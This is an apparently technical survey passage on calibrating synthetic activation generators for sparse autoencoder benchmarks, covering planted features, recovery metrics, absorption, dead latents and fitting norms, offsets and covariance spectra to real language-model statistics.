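# Calibrating synthetic activation generators to real model statistics

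## Benchmarks with planted features and the case for calibrating them

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called an *activation*. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings, often treats an activation as a mixture of *features*. Features are properties of the input, such as "written in French" or "mentions a dog", and each adds its own direction to the vector. A set of these directions is a *dictionary*. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs each activation from a few active units, is a widely used method for learning a dictionary.

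It is hard to establish how well an SAE does this job, because a trained network comes with no list of its features. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well, and no one assigns meanings to directions. Single neurons don't provide a list either, since many of them respond to several unrelated properties. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that researchers therefore estimate the features from activations or weights. These estimates come from the same methods whose accuracy is in doubt.

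Researchers have fallen back on indirect tests. The standard suite, SAEBench, measures, for example, how well a simple classifier can detect a text's language from a handful of SAE units, or how well a language model can predict from a written description when a unit will be active. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these tests and found that, at some settings, scores on two of them fell as training went on, so that an untrained SAE scored higher than a trained one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs whose directions were held close to random starting values got nearly the same scores as fully trained SAEs.

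A planted-feature benchmark supplies the missing list of features. The experimenter chooses the features first, writes a *generator* (a program that samples artificial activations from them), trains an SAE on the samples alone, and compares what the SAE learned with what the generator contained. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes synthetic studies, which can check a result against a known generating dictionary, from studies of language models, which have to validate each proposed feature by other means. The drawback of a planted-feature benchmark is that its score measures the SAE's performance on the generator's data, and real activations may be quite different. Researchers try to narrow that gap through *calibration*, which means setting the generator's parameters so that its samples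 share chosen statistics with real activations.

### The sparse linear model

Most of these generators follow one formula. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, whose benchmark has the same name as the paper, write it as

$$\mathbf{a}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbf{d}_i+\mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{d}_i$ the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ its coefficient on this sample and $\mathbf{b}$ a bias.

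The number of features $N$ and the number of dimensions $D$ determine how crowded the space is. Each feature's direction has length one, and the angles between directions control how much features interfere with each other. Each feature's coefficient is zero on most samples. Feature $i$ fires with probability $p_i$, and when it fires, the generator draws its strength from a distribution with its own mean and spread, replacing any negative draw with zero. The firing probabilities control how common each feature is, and their sum is the average number of features active on one sample, called L0. Together with the strengths, they also control the norm of the activations. The bias shifts every sample away from the origin by the same amount. Other parameters can make some pairs of features fire together more often than chance, or make one feature fire only when another does. SynthSAEBench correlates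 firings by thresholding correlated Gaussian draws. Its standard configuration has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features active per sample.

The formula builds in a claim about real networks, the *linear representation hypothesis*. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define it for a given list of interpretable properties $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_d$ of the input. The hypothesis holds for a layer's activation $h$ if one can assign every property a direction of its own, $\mathbf{w}_1$ to $\mathbf{w}_d$, so that on inputs $\mathbf{x}$ from the data

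$$h(\mathbf{x})\approx \rho_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_1+\rho_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_2+\dots+\rho_d(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_d.$$

Each property contributes a fixed direction in proportion to its value, and the contributions add up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that this hypothesis may not hold for every concept in a real model, but it holds by construction in their generator. They conclude that an SAE that fails on the generator's data is unlikely to work on a real model, though success on that data doesn't show that an SAE will work on a real one.

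When features outnumber dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles. This arrangement is called *superposition*, and Prieto and colleagues require that each feature's direction have a nonzero inner product with at least one other, and that some decoder still be able to recover each feature's value to within a stated error. The smallest case has two features in one dimension, with directions $+1$ and $-1$. A positive number then indicates the first feature and a negative number the second. This reading fails only when both features fire at once, which is rare if both are sparse. A decoder has to be nonlinear to exploit this. Shi and colleagues note that every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained here, while for a decoder that sets negative values to zero, the unexplained share approaches zero as the features become sparser.

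### Training an SAE on the samples

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a list of mostly zero numbers, and the decoder turns that list back into an activation:

$$\mathbf{f}=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{f}$ belongs to one *latent*, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. Together, the columns form the learned dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets weak responses to zero. The TopK variant keeps only the $k$ largest responses, which fixes the SAE's own L0. Other variants add a penalty to the loss that grows as more latents respond, or as they respond more strongly. Each training step draws a batch of samples and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared distance between $\mathbf{a}$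 and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ plus any penalty. Training does not use the planted directions.

For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training on 200 million samples in batches of 1,024, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100. They also recommend 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of planted features, because, they say, SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. Nobody has counted the features of a language model, so the one-to-four ratio is a guess.

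### Two recovery scores on three features

After training, the experimenter compares the two dictionaries. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) compares directions. It takes the absolute cosine similarity between every latent and every planted feature, pairs them one to one so that the total similarity is as large as possible, and averages over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\in\text{matching}}\big|\mathbf{w}_j^{\top}\mathbf{d}_i\big|,$$

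with $L$ latents of unit direction $\mathbf{w}_j$. *F1* compares firings. SynthSAEBench assigns each latent to the planted feature nearest to it in direction and treats the latent as a detector of that feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is truly active, recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. The benchmark reports the average over latents.

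Suppose a generator has three features at right angles: "animal", "dog" and "French". Of 100 samples, "animal" fires on 40, always with strength 3. "Dog" fires on 10 of those 40, with strength 4, and never without "animal". "French" fires on 20 samples, independently of the other two. An SAE with three latents might end up like this:

| Latent | Learned direction | Fires on | Nearest feature | Cosine | Precision | Recall | F1 |
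|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | animal | the 30 animal samples without a dog | animal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.857 |
| 2 | 0.6 animal + 0.8 dog | the 10 dog samples | dog | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | French | the 20 French samples | French | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The MCC is (1.0 + 0.8 + 1.0)/3, or 0.933, and the mean F1 is (0.857 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.952. Yet this SAE reconstructs every sample exactly. On a dog sample the two features contribute three units of "animal" and four of "dog", which is five units of latent 2's direction. Latent 1 stays silent there because its encoder can subtract three quarters of the "dog" coefficient from the "animal" coefficient, which leaves zero. The SAE is even sparser than the generator, with 0.6 latents active on average against 0.7 features, so a training objective that rewards accuracy and sparsity prefers the wrong dictionary to the right one.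 (With strengths that vary from sample to sample the reconstruction would only be approximate, but the incentive remains.)

This failure is called *absorption*. A latent for a specific feature takes over the direction of a general one, and the general latent stops firing where the specific one fires. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that a latent's failure to fire does not show that the information is absent from the activation. On a real model, an analyst would find an "animal" latent with unexplained gaps. Here the planted features are known, so the analyst can see which latents fired in its place.

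An SAE can also get a perfect F1 score while missing a feature, even though its MCC falls. Suppose the SAE learns "animal" and "dog" perfectly, but its third latent is a second copy of "animal" that fires whenever the first does. One-to-one matching pairs the extra copy with "French", where its cosine is zero, and the MCC drops to 0.667. F1 lets both copies match "animal" and stays at 1.0. SynthSAEBench therefore also reports the number of distinct features that the latents match, as a share of all latents, which is two thirds in this case. The MCC can also overlook missed features, because it divides by the smaller of the two dictionary sizes. An SAE with 4,096 latents is scored on only 4,096 of the 16,384 features, and missing the other 12,288 does not lower its score.

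Scores from the three studies are also not directly comparable, because the studies define their metrics differently. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses "MCC" for the correlation between planted and learned coefficients, and calls the average cosine of matched directions "decoder cosine similarity". Korznikov and colleagues match each planted feature to its nearest latent, even if several features share the same latent, and count the features with a cosine above 0.8.

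### From identical features to hierarchies

The first generators were deliberately simple. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained very small networks to compress planted feature values into fewer dimensions. It began with what it called uniform superposition, in which all features are independent, equally important and equally sparse. The networks arranged the features as pentagons, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. The paper noted that some of this structure was probably specific to the toy model.

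In the same year, Sharkey and colleagues generated features with unequal firing probabilities. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes their method. The method scatters 512 directions over a sphere in 256 dimensions, draws correlated random numbers as firing probabilities, shrinks them more strongly for features later in the list, and rescales them so that about five features fire per sample. Each feature that fires gets a strength drawn uniformly between zero and one. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) kept the same number of features and dimensions and the decaying frequencies, but made features co-occur by dividing them into twelve groups and choosing the active ones from a single group at a time. They describe activating three features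 per sample but report 36, the number that three from each of the twelve groups would give. The data their SAEs trained on would be much less sparse with 36 active features than with three.

Later generators added hierarchies because absorption depends on them. A feature like "dog" can take over from "animal" only if one implies the other. Several groups built small hierarchical generators for single papers before SynthSAEBench arranged 10,880 of its features into 128 trees, where a child can fire only if its parent does and siblings exclude each other. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson, 2026) takes its hierarchy from physics. It places data on the branching clusters that random connections form at the percolation threshold, where very large clusters first appear. Known exponents fix the cluster statistics at that threshold,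 so the experimenter has nothing to tune, but a language model's features may not follow the same exponents.

### What current generators take from real data

Over the same years, authors began describing their generators as realistic. The table separates what they measured on real data from what they chose.

| Generator | Taken from real data | Chosen by the experimenters |
|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Mean (28) and standard deviation (5) of the activation norm, from layer 10 of the language model Pythia-160m | 16,384 features in 768 dimensions; firing probabilities from 0.4 down to 0.0005; correlations; trees; nearly orthogonal random directions; size of the bias |
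| Sanity-check study, by Korznikov and colleagues | Nothing fitted; long-tailed firing rates follow a qualitative observation on real SAEs | 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions; about 20 active; independent firings; spread of the strengths |
| Activation-outlier study, by Simon and colleagues | One ratio, mean offset to per-token variation, which the authors also measured on 454 combinations of model and layer | A single dominant dimension that carries the offset; the remaining settings |
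| Sparse-coding study, by Choi and colleagues | Nothing fitted; the sweeps follow qualitative evidence of large dictionaries and uneven frequencies | 3,072 to 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions; 60 active; four degrees of unevenness; independent selection |
| Bag-of-words superposition, by Prieto and colleagues | Frequencies and co-occurrence of 10,000 words in Wikipedia text | Vocabulary; length of each text block; on-off feature values; number of dimensions |

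The last row is a different kind of benchmark, built from word occurrences in text. Prieto and colleagues mark which of 10,000 frequent words occur in a block of 20 text records and train an autoencoder to compress that list. The co-occurrence is as rich as in real text. For example, months cluster with their neighbours, and "December" clusters with "Christmas". But word statistics may differ from the statistics of the features a language model computes from those words, and the autoencoder learns its directions rather than having them planted.

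*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), comes closest to the logic of calibration, though only for the offset ratio. They varied this ratio in artificial data and found that the share of latents that never fire (dead latents) rose with it. They then found a strong rank correlation between the ratio and the share of dead latents on real activations.

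*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) matches its synthetic data to its experiments on real activations only in size, with 768 dimensions and 4,096 concepts, 40 of them active. The figure of 4,096 comes from the SAE that the experimenters chose to train, so the synthetic data partly matches their own settings. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, also built artificial activations from known directions, but their result on this data did not hold for a real model. When two features occurred together in the artificial data, a sufficiently wide SAE responded with roughly the latents that each feature activated alone. In a language model, some of the latents that responded to a noun stopped responding when an adjective preceded it.

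As of October 2026, no preprint appears to describe a generator fitted jointly to norms, the covariance spectrum (how activation variance is spread across directions) and co-occurrence, though one may exist in code or forum posts. SynthSAEBench, the most elaborate of these planted-feature benchmarks, reports matching two numbers.

### Why the settings matter, and two views of calibration

The hand-picked settings differ widely. In the long-tailed version of the sanity-check generator, the most common feature can fire about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. In SynthSAEBench the ratio is 800, and in the baseline of Choi and colleagues all features are equally frequent. The three generators average 20, 34 and 60 active features, respectively.

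These differences matter because recovery scores are sensitive to them. With equal frequencies and 60 active features, Choi and colleagues found that a TopK SAE recovered 3,072 planted directions at an average cosine of 0.982. The average fell to 0.810 with twice as many directions, 0.227 with three times as many, and 0.181 with four times as many. The last figure is hardly better than chance, since a random planted direction in SynthSAEBench, which has the same number of dimensions, has a nearest neighbour at a cosine of about 0.15. The number of planted directions can therefore determine whether TopK appears to recover them almost perfectly or barely at all, and Choi and colleagues say it is unclear which of their settings is closest to real activations.

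A generator can also omit difficulties found in real activations. Using an identical SAE, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, and they traced the difference to the offset ratio. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report models in which up to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. On such a model, an SAE can explain 99.96% of the total variance while missing a third of the variance in all other directions. A generator whose samples spread evenly around the origin would expose neither problem, so an SAE design that handles both badly could rank first.

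If a benchmark score depends on the generator's settings, and some of those settings affect statistics that experimenters can measure on a real model, then experimenters should measure those statistics and fit the settings to them. Fitting each statistic removes a choice that could accidentally favour one method, and scores on well-fitted samples should better indicate how a method performs on real activations.

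The opposing view is that these statistics can be measured, but that matching them doesn't show that a generator's features are realistic. Norms and the spectrum describe activations as a whole, and many different dictionaries could produce the same values. Firing rates and co-occurrence describe features, so measuring them on a real model means first deciding what its features are, usually by training an SAE, which is the kind of method being tested. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that without access to the true features they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the depth of the hierarchy or the degree of superposition. On this view, calibration moves the unverifiable assumptions from the visible parameter list to the choice of measurement method, where readers are less likely to look for them. The results of Choi and colleagues give the objection some support,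 because changing the number of features took TopK from 0.982 to 0.181, and no one can measure that number directly from real activations.

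## Fitting norms, means and the covariance spectrum

An experimenter can measure the norms (lengths), mean and covariance of a model's activations without knowing any of the model's features. The covariance matrix records how each pair of coordinates varies together. Its eigenvalues give the variance along a set of perpendicular directions, and listed in descending order they form the *spectrum*.

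### Which activations to measure

Researchers train many language-model SAEs on the *residual stream*, the vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. The statistics should come from the layer on which the SAE would train, since they can change abruptly with depth, often because of very few tokens. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in six models that the norm of a text's first token typically jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers. In Pythia-410M, the jump occurs at layer 5 regardless of the text. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that one coordinate of the first token's activation is 17,536 at layer 8 of the same model. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that these massive activations appear only in intermediate layers in the Llama and Qwen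 families.

One such token can determine almost the whole spectrum. Let $M$ be the squared norm of a text's first token and $R$ the summed squared norms of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the largest singular value of the text's activation matrix satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2\ \ge\ M+\alpha R,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. All the squared singular values add up to $M+R$, so the leading direction accounts for at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total. In a text of 512 tokens whose first is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, that share is 99.95%. At 100 times the length it is still 95%. Subtracting the average hardly helps, since the average contains only 1/512 of the first token's vector. The average itself suffers too: in the 1,000-fold case, the first token moves it by about two typical norms.

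An intervention on Llama 3 8B supports this account. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the contribution that gives the first token's activation its large norm. The entropy of the spectrum then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and higher entropy means that variance is more evenly spread. Pooling all tokens from a layer where the first token has such a large norm would fit the generator mainly to that one token in each text.

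One remedy, used by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, is to drop activations whose norm lies more than five standard deviations from the mean. The outliers themselves inflate the standard deviation, but if they all have about the same length, the rule still catches them when they make up fewer than one token in 26. Simon and colleagues keep every token and replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the samples. The average and the geometric median nearly coincide on 15 of their 19 models. On the other four, a few very long tokens make the average 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the median. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of an SAE's latents were dead before training. Subtracting the average raised the share to 89%, and subtracting the geometric median lowered it to zero.

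Dropping the outliers is appropriate only if the SAE will also train without them. If the real training set includes first tokens, a faithful generator should emit massive vectors at the rate they occur in that set, and the experimenter should fit the ordinary tokens separately.

The number of samples matters most for the spectrum. If the true variance is 1 in each of $D$ directions, random-matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues measured from $n$ independent samples will spread between roughly $(1-\sqrt{D/n})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{D/n})^2$. In 768 dimensions, 7,680 samples give eigenvalues from 0.47 to 1.73. This spread is sampling noise, though it can look like structure. With 768,000 samples, the range narrows to between 0.94 and 1.06. Activations at neighbouring tokens resemble each other, so a real measurement needs more tokens than this formula suggests. Wang and colleagues collected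 10 million vectors for each type of activation and checked that the spectrum was stable at that size.

### What a matched norm determines

For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took norm statistics from Pythia-160m, with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 5. These imply a mean squared norm of $28^2+5^2=809$. First tokens with massive norms cannot have contributed much to these figures, because if one token in 1,024 were a first token, a first-token norm above about 190 would push the standard deviation above 5.

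In the sparse linear model, the squared norm of an activation is the sum of the squared coefficients, plus a term for each pair of active features whose directions overlap, plus terms for the bias. With nearly orthogonal directions the overlap terms are small and of either sign, so they largely cancel. The benchmark's bias has length 0.5 and adds only 0.25. What remains is

$$809\ \approx\ \text{L0}\times c^2,$$

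where $c$ is a typical coefficient (strictly, the root mean square over firings). Ten active features with coefficients of 9.0 satisfy this equation, as do 34 with coefficients of 4.9 and 100 with coefficients of 2.8. SynthSAEBench is the middle case, with mean strengths running from 5.0 for the most common feature to 4.0 for the rarest. The norm is equally compatible with a generator three times as sparse or three times as dense.

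If $K$ features are active on a sample, each with strength $c$, the norm is about $c\sqrt{K}$. When many rare features fire independently, $K$ varies around L0 with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\text{L0}}$. That variation changes $\sqrt{K}$ by about one half, whatever L0 is, so the norm's standard deviation is about $c/2$. The measured standard deviation of 5 would then imply coefficients of 10 and, given the mean norm, an L0 of only 8.

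If features tend to fire together, however, $K$ varies more, and the inference fails. The table shows how much variation each L0 requires.

| L0 | Typical coefficient | S.d. of the norm under independent firing | S.d. of $K$ under independent firing | S.d. of $K$ needed for a norm s.d. of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 34 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 12 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 10 | 35 |

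A generator averaging 100 active features per sample can match both norm statistics if some samples have 65 active features and others 135. Different combinations of sparsity and co-firing can produce the same norm statistics, so the norm alone cannot determine either. SynthSAEBench must get much of its spread in norm from its trees, correlations and uneven feature strengths, because 34 independent features of equal strength would give a standard deviation of only about 2.4.

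Uneven feature strengths also widen the spread of the norm. If features fire independently and their strengths follow an exponential distribution, with many weak firings and a few strong ones, the norm's standard deviation rises from 0.5 to about 1.2 times the typical coefficient. The L0 estimated from the same two measurements is then about 49 instead of 8.

The choice among these settings affects the scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave all features the same standard deviation of strength and raised it from 0.5 to 10. MCC improved for every SAE design because strong firings make a direction easier to find, but F1 fell because weak firings are hard to tell from interference. The ranking also changed. In the standard configuration, the leading design is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested groups of latents that each have to reconstruct the activation by themselves. At high spread, the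 oldest design, which penalises the sum of the latents' responses, had the best MCC. The sweep did not hold the norm at 28, so it doesn't compare equally well-matched generators, but it shows that adjusting the strength distribution to fit the norm can change both the scores and the ranking.

### Mean offsets and outlier dimensions

The mean squared norm also combines two quantities that affect an SAE very differently. Let $\boldsymbol\mu$ be the average activation and $\boldsymbol\sigma$ the list of standard deviations, one for each coordinate. Then

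$$\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{a}\|^2=\|\boldsymbol\mu\|^2+\|\boldsymbol\sigma\|^2 .$$

Samples with a norm of 28 could be scattered around the origin or packed tightly around a distant point. The offset ratio of Simon and colleagues, $\gamma=\|\boldsymbol\mu\|/\|\boldsymbol\sigma\|$, distinguishes these cases. The offset supplies half of the mean squared norm at $\gamma=1$ and 96% at $\gamma=5$. Large ratios usually come from *outlier dimensions*, coordinates with a large, nearly constant value on every token. These are distinct from the massive first tokens, which are extreme on only a few inputs.

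Simon and colleagues generated artificial data from 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, with exactly five features active per sample, each with a strength of at least 0.5. They then added a constant to only one coordinate. Increasing that constant raised $\gamma$ from about 1 to about 50 without changing the features, their firing or their overlap, so any change in the results must come from the offset.

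The effect on latents begins before training. A latent's response to an activation $\mathbf{x}$ depends on the product of its encoder weights $\mathbf{w}$ with $\mathbf{x}$, which splits into a fixed part $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\mu$ and a varying part $\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)$. With random initial weights, the fixed part is negative for half the latents. If it is so negative that the varying part never compensates on any of $N$ test samples, the latent is dead. For roughly Gaussian variation, the share of latents that die in this way is

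$$P(\text{dead})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),\qquad C=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100,000 test samples $C$ is 4.26. The formula then gives almost no dead latents at $\gamma=1$, 20% at $\gamma=5$ and 42% at $\gamma=20$, with a limit of 50%. A TopK SAE loses far more, because a latent must also rank among the $k$ largest responses at least once. For 8,192 latents and $k=64$, the corresponding formula gives 94% at $\gamma=5$, with a limit of 99.2%.

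Training can slowly undo this damage, because the SAE has a bias that can learn the offset. At $\gamma$ up to 5, the bias had learned about 99% of the offset within 200,000 steps. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, it had learned only 50 to 70% after 2 million steps, and 75 to 90% of the latents were still dead. Starting the bias at the centre of the data removed the problem. At $\gamma=40$, the average cosine between a planted direction and its nearest latent was 0.97 with this change and 0.38 without it. The planted features were the same in both cases, so a benchmark with a large offset would mostly measure how each SAE initialises its bias.

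Matching the ratio $\gamma$ is not enough, because how quickly dead latents recover also depends on the absolute size of the offset. AlphaFold3 and one layer of the protein model ESM3 both have a ratio near 15, and about 98% of latents started dead on each. The offset has a length of about 80,000 for AlphaFold3 and 500 for the ESM3 layer. After equal training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3. A generator should therefore match the norm as well as $\gamma$, unless the experimenter rescales real and artificial activations to a common length before training.

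When token norms vary, the measured $\gamma$ can be too low, because tokens with large norms inflate $\boldsymbol\sigma$ and hide the offset. Simon and colleagues therefore normalise each token before computing the ratio, which raised it by a median factor of 2.5 across the layers of GPT-2 and 5.3 across those of the vision model DINOv3-7B. Without normalisation, the DINOv3-7B layers with higher ratios had fewer dead latents, the opposite of the expected relation.

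Matching the mean is simple. A generator's average activation is

$$\boldsymbol\mu=\mathbf{b}+\sum_i p_i m_i\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where feature $i$ fires with probability $p_i$ and mean strength $m_i$. Strengths are never negative, so common features contribute an offset even when the bias is zero. The experimenter subtracts this sum from the real mean and uses the result as the bias $\mathbf{b}$. The planted directions, the firings and the covariance stay as they were.

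How much the offset matters depends on the model. In the layers that Simon and colleagues tabulate, 33% of TopK latents started dead on GPT-2, 10% on Pythia-410M and 4% on Pythia-70M. Centring removed all of these dead latents, and they could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model in their collection. Getting the offset wrong is probably a minor error in a generator modelled on Pythia, but in one modelled on AlphaFold3 it would mean missing the main difficulty.

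### Published spectra

Papers mostly report summaries of the spectrum, most commonly the *effective rank*. This is $\exp(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k)$, where the shares $p_k$ are the spectrum normalized to sum to one. It equals the number of dimensions if variance is the same in all directions and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. The table gives it as a percentage of the number of dimensions.

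| Study | Activations | Effective rank | Shares computed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Residual streams and MLP outputs of several language models | about 90% | singular values |
| Wang and colleagues | Attention outputs of the same models | about 60% | singular values |
| Simon and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 11 | 45.5% | eigenvalues, each token normalised |
| Simon and colleagues | Pythia-410M, layer 18 | 31.1% | eigenvalues, each token normalised |
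| Simon and colleagues | Evo1 (a genomic model), layer 14 | 0.07% | eigenvalues, each token normalised |

(Attention outputs are what a layer adds after drawing on other tokens, and MLP outputs are what it adds after processing each token separately.)

The 90% and the 31% do not necessarily conflict. Eigenvalues of the covariance are proportional to squared singular values, and squaring increases the ratio between large and small values. A spectrum whose $k$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $1/k$ in 768 dimensions has an effective rank of 79% by the first definition and 20% by the second. Fitting a generator to a published effective rank with the wrong definition would therefore produce a spectrum very different from the one measured.

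Directions with small eigenvalues also affect the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the residual stream in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B from its leading directions and needed 96.9% of all directions to recover 99% of the model's predictive performance, measured against removing the activations altogether. For attention outputs, 39.1% was enough. A generator that reproduces only the top few dozen directions may explain much of the variance but omit a large part of what the model uses.

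Several studies describe spectra by a power law, $\lambda_k\propto k^{-\alpha}$, with one fitted exponent. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) applies it to activations inside feed-forward layers and reports a sharp change near $\alpha=1.2$, with at least half of the directions needed to cover 80% of the variance below that value and fewer than a tenth above it. The formula itself gives a more gradual change. In 768 dimensions, covering 80% of the variance takes 65% of the directions at $\alpha=0.5$, 24% at $\alpha=1$ and 8% at $\alpha=1.2$. Because the share falls so quickly in this range, a small error in the fitted exponent changes the generator considerably, and storing all the measured eigenvalues is safer than storing the exponent.

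The shape of the spectrum affects SAEs even after the mean is removed. In Evo1, four of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance, and 73% of latents were dead at initialisation after centring. When Simon and colleagues flattened the spectrum in small steps, the number of dead latents fell steadily to zero. Wang and colleagues found that SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B had more dead latents where the activations had lower effective rank. For SAEs with a million latents on attention outputs, initialising the latents inside the high-variance subspace and changing the optimiser reduced the dead share from 87% to below 1%. A generator with a nearly flat spectrum would not show the advantage of that method.

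### How planted features produce a covariance

The covariance of a generator follows from its formula. The bias is constant and drops out, which leaves

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{a})=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\operatorname{Cov}(c_i,c_j)\,\mathbf{d}_i\mathbf{d}_j^{\top}.$$

If features fire independently, only the terms with $i=j$ remain:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{a})=\sum_i v_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\mathbf{d}_i^{\top},\qquad v_i=p_i(m_i^2+s_i^2)-p_i^2m_i^2,$$

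where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the strength when the feature fires. Each feature contributes variance along its own direction. The contribution mixes frequency with strength, so a feature that fires on 1% of samples with strength 5 adds about 0.25, and so does one that fires on 0.1% of samples with strength 15.8.

An uneven spectrum can therefore come from uneven frequencies, unevenly spread directions, or features that fire together. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives, under its assumptions, that the covariance spectrum of a language model's token embeddings inherits the power law of the token frequencies. If 16,384 features of equal variance point in random directions in 768 dimensions, the eigenvalues range only from about 0.61 to 1.48 times their average. The directions that SAEs learn on real models are more clustered. *Empirical Evaluation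 of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fitted power laws with exponents between 0.54 and 0.72 to their spectrum. Over 768 dimensions, even an exponent of 0.54 makes the largest eigenvalue 36 times the smallest. Features that fire together make the spectrum uneven by adding variance along the sum of their directions.

The covariance doesn't reveal which of these produced it, or even how many features there are. Take two features in two dimensions, at right angles and each with variance 1. Their covariance is

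$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now take three independent features at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, each with variance 2/3. Their covariance is

$$\frac23\left[\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}\\\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}&\tfrac34\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}\\-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}&\tfrac34\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

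The two generators have the same covariance and, with a suitable bias, the same mean. An SAE that learns the horizontal and vertical directions has an MCC of 1.0 on the first generator but 0.933 on the second, where the vertical direction has a cosine of only 0.866 with its nearest planted feature. Samples with one active feature lie along two lines in the first case and three in the second, and a sparse method can use this difference. A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance has no such lines, so it is a useful baseline for testing synthetic samples. Whether matching the entire distribution would be enough is a separate question.

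### Imposing the real covariance

Adjusting the features' variances will not usually reproduce a measured covariance matrix, because in 768 dimensions the matrix has 295,296 distinct entries and SynthSAEBench has only 16,384 features. A linear transformation of the finished samples can reproduce the matrix exactly. The transformation combines *whitening*, which gives the samples equal variance in every direction, with *colouring*, which then gives them the target's variance in each direction.

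Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, write out both matrices for real activations, including those of Pythia-160M at layer 8. They decompose the covariance as $E\Lambda E^\top$, with eigenvectors in $E$ and eigenvalues in $\Lambda$. The matrix $\Lambda^{-1/2}E^\top$ whitens the centred activations, and $E\Lambda^{1/2}$ restores them. To calibrate a generator, an experimenter whitens with the generator's own matrices (subscript $g$) and then restores with those of the real model (subscript $r$):

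$$\mathbf{a}'=\boldsymbol\mu_r+T(\mathbf{a}-\boldsymbol\mu_g),\qquad T=E_r\Lambda_r^{1/2}\,Q\,\Lambda_g^{-1/2}E_g^{\top}.$$

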